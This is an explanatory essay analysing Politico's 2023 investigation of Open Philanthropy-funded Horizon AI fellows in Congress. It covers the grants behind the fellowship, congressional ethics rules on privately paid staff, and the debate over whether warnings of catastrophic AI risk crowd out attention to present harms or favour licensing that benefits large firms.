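# Politico's 2023 investigation of Open Philanthropy-funded AI fellows in Washington

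## What the article reported

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation by Brendan Bordelon. Its central claim is that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows work in such offices for a year or two while an outside body pays them. These fellows' salaries came through a small nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows belonged to a wider network of people and institutions funded by the foundation, and that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to the possibility that future AI might wipe out humanity. They feared that Congress would neglect the harm existing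 systems already do through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that this would benefit the leading AI companies.

Congress was then deciding whether and how to regulate AI. In June 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had said ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject and promised a series of private "AI Insight Forums". He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023). More than 60 senators attended the first on 13 September, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Later sessions covered copyright, national security and, on 6 December, "doomsday scenarios". When Bordelon's article came out, the forums had barely begun and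 most of the legislation was still to be written, so an aide who understood the technology could expect to be useful.

### The foundation, the movement and the fellowship

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its article *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Its causes include AI, global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, and it says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

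Open Philanthropy had never hidden its hope of affecting AI policy. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in the weeks before Joe Biden took office, it announced that it would fund "practice and influence" as well as research. It was concerned with what it called transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and above all with the catastrophes such software might cause. It was much less sure which laws would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might allow countries with lower safety standards to take the lead, and the foundation admitted that it often could not tell whether achieving a given policy goal would do good or harm. It therefore leaned towards research, advice to governments, and finding and supporting capable people. Paying for fellows fits that strategy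 well, because a funder can seek influence over AI policy this way without having a particular bill in mind.

Bordelon linked the foundation with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. By 2023 many people knew effective altruism mainly through Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Bordelon introduced it to his readers that way. Years later, an opportunities board on the movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. The advertisement shows that the movement and the fellowship are linked, but it is weak evidence of what the fellows believe.

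Open Philanthropy first offered the fellowship under its own name, inviting applications in 2021 from people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. He had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and while recruiting there he had met many engineers with no way into government. Horizon followed in 2022 as a separate nonprofit, with Zwetsloot as director. He described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time in policymaking for about ten weeks, talk to possible host offices until they and a host choose each other, and then work full time for the host while Horizon pays them. Most received a base salary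 of $105,000 a year, and recent graduates received $70,000.

### Where the fellows sat

Bordelon found that Schumer's three co-hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, had one too. His fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Politico also identified current or former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including CSET and the RAND Corporation, which has long advised the government.

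It is harder to establish what the fellows worked on each day. Young's office told Bordelon that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at Senate Commerce said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired directly, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some provisions on AI research. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said their fellows worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Offices have good reason to play down an outsider's part in their work, so these answers may understate what the fellows did. Still, by the accounts given to Bordelon, the fellows in two of the six congressional offices on his list worked mainly on something other than AI rules.

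Open Philanthropy's grant record for the first cohort lists 15 fellows and their hosts. Two fellows went to Congress (Heinrich's office and a Commerce subcommittee), three to federal agencies, and ten to think tanks and nonprofits such as the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several of the 15 hosts dealt with health or biological threats. Zwetsloot's example of a success from that year was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks.

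### Where the money went

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. The grant record lists the amount as $2,869,940. The foundation's spokesperson would not tell him how much it later spent on fellows. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and some support from other donors.

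The grants for which Bordelon gave figures total about $150 million, and the first cohort accounts for about 2 percent of that. Nearly two thirds went to CSET, with $55 million around its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. OpenAI received $30 million in 2017. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a May 2023 public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", had received $5.2 million. Bordelon also mentioned several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, without giving amounts.

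Nearly all of this can be checked, and it holds up with small differences. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* entry lists the same amount for CSET's launch grant, spread over five years. Bordelon and CSET's own site both put the 2021 grant at $42 million, but Open Philanthropy recorded $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry dates that smaller sum to August 2021. Nobody seems to have explained the difference. Open Philanthropy now lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, while Bordelon reported $10 million; this is most likely the same gift after a later increase.

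The description of the April gift to RAND matters more than these discrepancies. Bordelon wrote that it was for research into "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the foundation's name for its category of AI grants. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* entry, Matheny used the money to start a research fund on emerging technology and security and a training programme in technology policy. The foundation was therefore paying for a second scheme to prepare people for policy work, and describing it would have strengthened Bordelon's case.

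Bordelon's account of the money was accurate but, if anything, low, because he also missed other grants. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* entry lists $4 million in April 2023, a month before the extinction letter, in addition to the $5.16 million in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* entry for November 2022. At CNAS, he singled out a 2020 grant for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* entry for October 2020 lists such a grant at $116,744. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* entry for July 2022 lists a much larger award of $5.15 million over three years for AI governance. Good Ventures also recorded another $10.5 million for RAND in October 2023, the month of the article, part of it for the same training programme.

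### Documents and inferences

Bordelon's article uses several kinds of evidence, which vary a good deal in strength. The strongest are the grant records and the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website. They establish who paid, who received the money and where the fellows worked, and the people concerned had published most of this information themselves. Photographs from the September forum show two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, in a room closed to the press. The critics' judgements and the replies came from interviews. Bordelon also used a leaked email about a licensing proposal. RAND confirmed the email's contents, but the sender was a scientist on RAND's staff, not a Horizon fellow.

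Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". "Appear" was a fair word for his evidence, which did not show a fellow changing a bill. He quoted no fellow and identified no clause that one had drafted. He based his description of fellows' work on an Open Philanthropy web page that mentions "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Those words come from the 2021 call for applicants, which the foundation wrote before it had chosen anyone. They are part of a general description of work in a congressional office, which also lists preparing for hearings and building coalitions.

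The claims are probably true all the same, because technical fellows in Congress do work on bills, whoever pays them. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist who came to the Senate in 2023 through the fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), lists technical analysis of proposed AI legislation first among her duties there. Horizon's fellows in AI posts probably did some similar work. But helping with a bill doesn't necessarily mean slanting it, let alone slanting it on a funder's behalf. To show that fellows did this for the foundation, Bordelon would have needed something like a message from it to a fellow, or a draft that changed after a fellow handled it, and he had neither. His evidence makes it plausible that fellows influenced bills, but doesn't show in which direction.

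Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told readers of a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". In saying that the fellows were directly influencing policy, Lazzaro presented Bordelon's inference as a finding. The word "covertly" is hard to reconcile with Bordelon's heavy use of the foundation's and Horizon's own websites, although few people in Washington were probably reading those pages, and some of Bordelon's sources did complain that the arrangement was hard to see.

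The headline has the same problem, since "took over" implies control and the numbers are modest. Bordelon named the offices of four senators out of a hundred, and two committees. TechCongress, an older fellowship, expected to place 24 technologists in Congress in 2023 alone, according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023), and the AAAS sent a special AI cohort of six that autumn. The nine Insight Forums heard 165 guests, by the count of Fortune (2023), from many companies and interests. The fellows' positions may matter more than their number. Three of the four senators who ran the forums had a Horizon fellow on staff, and a few well-placed aides can have a great deal of influence in a legislature where hardly anyone knows the subject. This supports a claim that the programme had unusual access for one so young, but not a claim that it took over. The wider network of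 grants was large, but it adds no evidence that anyone in it controlled a decision in Congress.

### A shortage both sides recognised

Bordelon reported that the network's supporters and critics agreed it had grown largely because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. He quoted only Zwetsloot on this point, who has an obvious interest in it. Zwetsloot said that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

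There is other evidence of the shortage. When Open Philanthropy planned the programme in 2021, it noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for every fellow it selected the year before, and that 100 congressional offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile for donors, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. The demand has lasted, as Founders Pledge reported more than 50 Horizon placements, and in July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* was inviting students to apply for the 2027 cohort.

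If Congress relies on experts paid by outside groups, it matters which groups can pay. In late September 2023, civil-society organisations including Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and the American Civil Liberties Union held a briefing on Capitol Hill about the threat existing AI systems pose to civil rights. One senator, Cory Booker, attended. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the network's main critics in Bordelon's article, thought the network had more money, influence and zeal than this loose alliance. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she said of the other side. Raji had herself been a guest at the September forum, so the critics were not excluded from it. Bordelon gave no budget or staff numbers for the civil-society groups, so the size of the mismatch rests on Raji's judgement, but nothing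 in his article suggests that they paid anyone working in a senator's office.

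## Whether privately paid fellows are a conflict of interest

Outside groups were paying for congressional staff long before Horizon existed. Senate records of such fellows go back to 1988, and their sponsors include universities, scientific societies and industry groups, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Bordelon that Horizon's programme was a conflict of interest. He objected to Open Philanthropy paying for work on AI, and he can hardly have meant that private pay is always wrong, since POGO itself places fellows in Congress.

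### Who controls a fellow

Horizon chooses who becomes a fellow. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test, according to the call for the 2027 cohort that Binghamton University published. After the ten weeks of training, Horizon helps fellows find a host, including through introductions and interview practice, but the fellow and the office decide on the match.

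A fellow who stays for two years can spend the first at a think tank and the second in Congress. The host directs the fellow's work in both places, so Horizon has the most influence before the placement begins, when it selects and trains fellows.

A sponsor can also have a say in whether a fellow stays. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy said a second term would require its own agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's, so a fellow in the first cohort who hoped to stay on had some reason to please the foundation. There is no sign that the foundation used this power. By 2023 its spokesperson, Mike Levine, described extensions as a choice for fellows and their hosts.

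### What the law permits

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows in the federal government and on Capitol Hill. He was right about federal agencies. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, which contains the Act, lets an agency borrow an employee from a state government, a university or certain kinds of nonprofit for up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend the loan by two more.

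He was probably wrong about Capitol Hill. The Act's definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but no member's office or committee. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies", but a senator's office is not much like the ones listed. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the claim.

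Fellows in Congress fall instead under each chamber's ethics rules, which directly address the kind of conflict Stretton described. Both chambers forbid members to accept private money or free labour for official work, and both make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. In the House, an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying one of its scientists while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may take her as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

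The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow paid primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict. A foundation can sponsor a fellow, since the committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) gives a foundation as its example of a sponsor.

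It is harder to say whether Horizon's first Senate fellows could work on AI. Their pay came from a foundation that got most of its money from one couple, which is close to what the rule describes. But the committee's guidance doesn't define "interest", and the wording may once have been looser. POGO's 2016 *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes the Senate manual's restriction as covering "the individual company or industry", with no comma after "individual", and a private donor is neither. No ethics committee seems to have ruled on Horizon, and Bordelon quoted nobody who accused a particular fellow of breaking the rule.

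### The critics' case

The other ethics specialist in Bordelon's article was David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms. Together, Stretton and Skaggs made a case that rests on four claims:

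1. Open Philanthropy, or Moskovitz behind it, has a stake in AI policy.
2. Horizon's fellows work on AI policy.
3. The funder can affect who gets a fellowship or what the fellow does.
4. Lawmakers and the public cannot easily see where the money comes from.

Most of the replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy concern the funder's control over fellows, but a conflict of interest can exist without control. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if the company has never contacted the judge. The Senate rule similarly restricts which subjects a fellow may work on according to who pays the fellow, whether or not the payer gives instructions.

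### The funder's stake in AI

Open Philanthropy had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its ties to OpenAI gave it little financial interest in the company. The $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017 was a grant for safety work, and Levine stressed that it bought no shares. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and by 2023 Asana and OpenAI shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. Altman's investment gave him a reason to want Asana to prosper, but it did not give Moskovitz a share of OpenAI.

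The ties to Anthropic did involve money. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, so AI legislation could raise or lower the value of his stake. Luke Muehlhauser, the foundation's senior programme officer for AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors, though Levine said he had no financial interest in it. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

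Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropic work, and in 2025 he transferred the stake to charity. This answers the suspicion that he wanted to make himself richer, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of a conflict. A foundation that expects the proceeds of Anthropic shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the pledge doesn't affect Karnofsky's family tie. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He was probably right, since Open Philanthropy was already spending tens of millions on AI safety and policy before Anthropic existed, but conflict-of-interest rules exist partly so that nobody has to guess at motives.

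The foundation's larger stake in AI policy is its belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Stretton's principle covers such beliefs too, because he thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. The first restriction is much broader, since almost every foundation has views on the subjects it pays people to study.

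Stretton went too far when he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Moskovitz held shares in one AI company, and Blumenthal's fellow had just left another, but neither company was paying the fellows.

### What the fellows worked on

At least some Horizon fellows worked on AI policy, according to their hosts. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee told Bordelon that the committee's fellow worked under policy staff "to advance our priorities on AI". Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices stressed that the senators made their own decisions, and Blumenthal's office added that he put consumers before industry.

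Supervision addresses the fear that fellows are making policy by themselves, but it does little to answer a charge of conflict of interest. Congressional rules limit what a supervisor may assign, and even a closely supervised fellow can be working on a bill that those rules put off limits.

There was better evidence by late 2025, some of it from Horizon. The Washington Examiner found two fellows' profiles on Horizon's site that mentioned export controls, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China that many effective altruists favour. One fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls", and the other had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, had also introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.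 His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Bordelon could not show in 2023 that fellows were working on a policy the movement favoured, and the profiles do show that. But national-security hawks want the same controls, and a Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee would be interested in China without a foundation's influence.

### How independent is Horizon?

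Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. Levine said Horizon's founders had at first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

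The claim about screening is in tension with an earlier recruitment document. In a Google document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. When Bordelon looked, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

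The document and the denial can both be accurate, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and think it exaggerated. Still, a fellowship for people interested in climate change would attract few applicants who thought the climate didn't matter. By recruiting on interest, the foundation could expect fellows who leaned towards its own concerns without asking what they believed. It is unclear how far the fellows leaned that way. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. By the paper's count, they have worked in nine Republican and six Democratic offices.

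Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and hosts set their own agenda, and had a fundraising policy of refusing money from donors who wanted to influence "specific policy outcomes". That policy would exclude a company that wanted a clause in a bill, but not Open Philanthropy, which had long said that it was unsure which laws would help and wanted capable people in government who shared its concerns. Two years later, Horizon similarly told the Washington Examiner that its donors and fellows spanned the political spectrum and that hosts entirely determined the fellows' work.

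Horizon's funding is a more concrete measure of its independence. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings now provide part of the answer. Grantable, which compiles them, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that in a single grant in 2023, the year in which Zwetsloot was defending Horizon's independence. That grant was 39 percent of the three-year total, but nearly 99 percent of what Grantable lists for 2023. The filings may miss some donors, and a grant of this size was presumably meant to last several years, but Horizon still relied heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna in 2023. A charity in that position doesn't have to take orders from its main donors, but it would risk losing much of its funding if it lost their approval.

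Grantable lists no money from Good Ventures to Horizon for 2024. About 95 percent of that year's recorded money came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. Donors recommend gifts from these charitable accounts, but the tax filings list the manager as the giver. The filings therefore don't show whether Horizon found new donors or its old ones gave by another route.

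### What the public can see

Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly separate foundation. The comparison is useful because AIPAC wants to influence policy rather than make a profit. If people would want to know about that arrangement, a funder's convictions are enough to justify disclosure, though perhaps not a ban.

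Existing disclosure rules do not do what Skaggs wanted. A senator who hosts an outside-paid fellow for more than four weeks must report the source and amount of the pay when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. For a Horizon fellow, the source is Horizon, and nobody has to name its donors. POGO pointed out that other sponsors benefit from the same gap. An institute that promotes Asian Pacific American representation had sent four fellows to Congress with backing from companies and the American Petroleum Institute, but the fellows' forms named only the institute that sent them.

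Compliance was also poor. POGO compared the AAAS's list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 with the Senate's files and found that only 42 percent of these fellows had submitted even one of the required forms. The forms were kept on paper in a Senate office. The House collected no reports, so it could not track who was paying its fellows.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy did better than this in 2023. Horizon's website named its fellows and their hosts, and Open Philanthropy published its first grant to Horizon. Skaggs's suspicion that they were hiding the connection is therefore weak, but he is right to demand better rules. Large gifts through donor-advised funds have since strengthened the case for such rules.

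### Would the same rule catch everyone?

Levine and Zwetsloot both answered the charge partly by pointing to other sponsors, including the AAAS and TechCongress. The AAAS example looked weaker seven weeks later, when *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the association's special cohort of six AI fellows in the Senate. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, had suggested the programme to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. The fellows were in place by October, including one each with Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

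The AAAS said that the companies could not choose the fellows or their offices, which is also Horizon's main defence. The companies' interest was far more direct than Moskovitz's, since Congress was considering whether to regulate their products. Stretton objected to this funding too, comparing it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Horizon had also given the programme $150,000, from what Zwetsloot called leftover general funds.

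The five companies supplied about 35 percent of the cohort's money, so the fellows' pay did not come "primarily" from one industry and the Senate rule's restriction on their work may not have applied. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's whole first cohort, so the restriction may have applied to those fellows. A rule meant to keep out special interests would then, strangely, be harder on a couple who had promised to give away their profits than on companies that had made no such promise. The same Senate guidance also contains a simpler version, under which fellows may not work on the interests of any outside body that funds their programme. Applied strictly, this would keep both groups from working on AI.

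TechCongress has gone furthest to avoid the problem. It began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it was refusing corporate donations and relying on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon he was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. Moore started TechCongress because, as a congressional aide struggling with a cybersecurity bill, he found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions and ended up asking a big technology company. Without an outside-paid fellow, an office in that position may turn to a lobbyist, whose conflict of interest is worse.

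Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, instead compared Open Philanthropy to Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive. He told Politico that it was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt by placing people around Washington and funding them. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, was paying for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies. The cases are similar in that both donors made fortunes in technology and paid for experts inside government. But Schmidt's case involved the executive branch, which most of the congressional rules don't govern.

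If Congress took Stretton's wider principle literally and banned fellows from any subject on which their sponsor has policy interests, it would lose most of its outside experts. The ban would rule out Horizon's and the AAAS's AI fellows. It would also have ruled out the nuclear engineer whom the American Nuclear Society paid in 2016 while he worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed, a case POGO had criticised. A civil-liberties group could not pay for a fellow to work on surveillance, and POGO's own fellows could not work on government oversight. In practice POGO asks less of its fellows. They agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO and may discuss only employment matters with it, and POGO publishes their stipends.

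A ban based on financial interest would be easier to defend, and disclosure of the original donors would address concerns about their views. The ban would keep fellows from working on AI legislation if any of their pay came from AI companies. It would probably have applied to Horizon's first Senate fellows too, because of Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic, but it would still allow funding from a foundation that had strong views on AI and no investments in it.

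### Hiring the experts instead

Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for its own experts. It did so from 1972 until the mid-1990s through the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. In June 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* set out proposals to rebuild something like it, hire more committee staff, or expand the technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, put the cost of a new assessment office at close to $100 million a year. Horizon's recorded grants averaged about a tenth of that.

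Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, generally welcomes privately funded fellows, especially if they stay in government. But he told Transformer that he couldn't see why Congress should rely on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. He had complained in 2023 that most fellows leave within a year or two. Moore said two thirds of TechCongress's fellows want to stay in Congress, but just under a third manage to.

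Horizon has grown. By July 2026 it counted more than 100 fellows and alumni, and said over 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. It now offers most fellows $130,000 a year and has added a senior grade, at $190,000 or more, for people who lead projects and advise senior officials. It has also started a separate program to place experienced AI specialists in the executive branch as quickly as possible.

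## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces present harms and favours large AI firms

The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had a larger worry, that Congress could end up with bad AI policy even if it settled every question about the fellows' pay. Bordelon's article presents two of their arguments as one. The displacement argument is that Congress has little attention for technology, and a well-funded network directs that attention to catastrophic risk, so the harm AI already does goes unaddressed. The capture argument is that the network favours government licensing of advanced AI, which benefits the leading firms because only rich firms can comply.

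Either effect could occur without the other. A Congress preoccupied with extinction might pass nothing, which would leave AI companies unregulated but create no licensing system. Or it might pass a strong privacy law in the same year as a licensing law that protected OpenAI from competitors.

### Congress's limited attention

Raji told Politico that the network's view of AI was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She expected it to lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. A law against building dangerous future systems, for example, would not help a job applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects today.

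Venkatasubramanian called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and wanted to know how likely the predicted disasters were. He also said people in Washington felt that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If so, even a well-founded warning about catastrophe takes up time that Congress could have spent on something else.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for RAND, replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. This is a good answer for a think tank, which can hire another researcher, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where the answer is weaker because Congress can't easily add weeks to its calendar.

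The network got some attention in Congress. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon described as a well-known effective altruist, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". There is no sign, however, that Romney would otherwise have worked on bias or privacy.

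The licensing plan that worried Raji also dealt with present harms. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee for privacy and technology, announced it on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET lists its five parts: a licensing system under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reported that licences would cover sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The civil-rights groups that briefed Congress later that month would have been familiar with most of this list.

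### Survey experiments on distraction

The best direct test of whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms was conducted on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The later studies also asked how likely the outcomes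 were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

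In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. In the larger third study, which included the same question, ratings did not drop. Participants in that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

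These experiments measure what members of the public think just after reading a few headlines, so they are weak evidence about legislators' agendas. A survey participant can easily worry about two things, while a senator with one technology aide has to choose which bill to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. Finding out would require comparing similar congressional offices with and without Horizon fellows to see whether those with fellows did less on bias or privacy, which nobody seems to have done.

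Public opinion gives politicians a reason to keep working on present harms, whatever their aides believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

### Who wanted licensing

The first premise of the capture argument, that people in the network favoured licensing, is well supported. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Scharre of CNAS also supported it. CSET's executive director told the same committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

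Alstott went furthest, emailing a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday said Alstott made this request because the proposal wasn't final. Open Philanthropy made its first grant of the year to RAND that same month, but Hiday said the foundation's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

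People in Washington often share private drafts, but 40 staffers is a large audience for one, and the public couldn't know who was behind it. The email is the clearest evidence in Bordelon's article that someone in the network pressed Congress for a particular policy, but it doesn't show that Blumenthal and Hawley got their plan from Alstott.

Alstott wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Such licences are meant to limit how many organisations have the technology, so the concentration Raji feared would be partly deliberate. They disagreed about whether the danger from advanced AI justified it.

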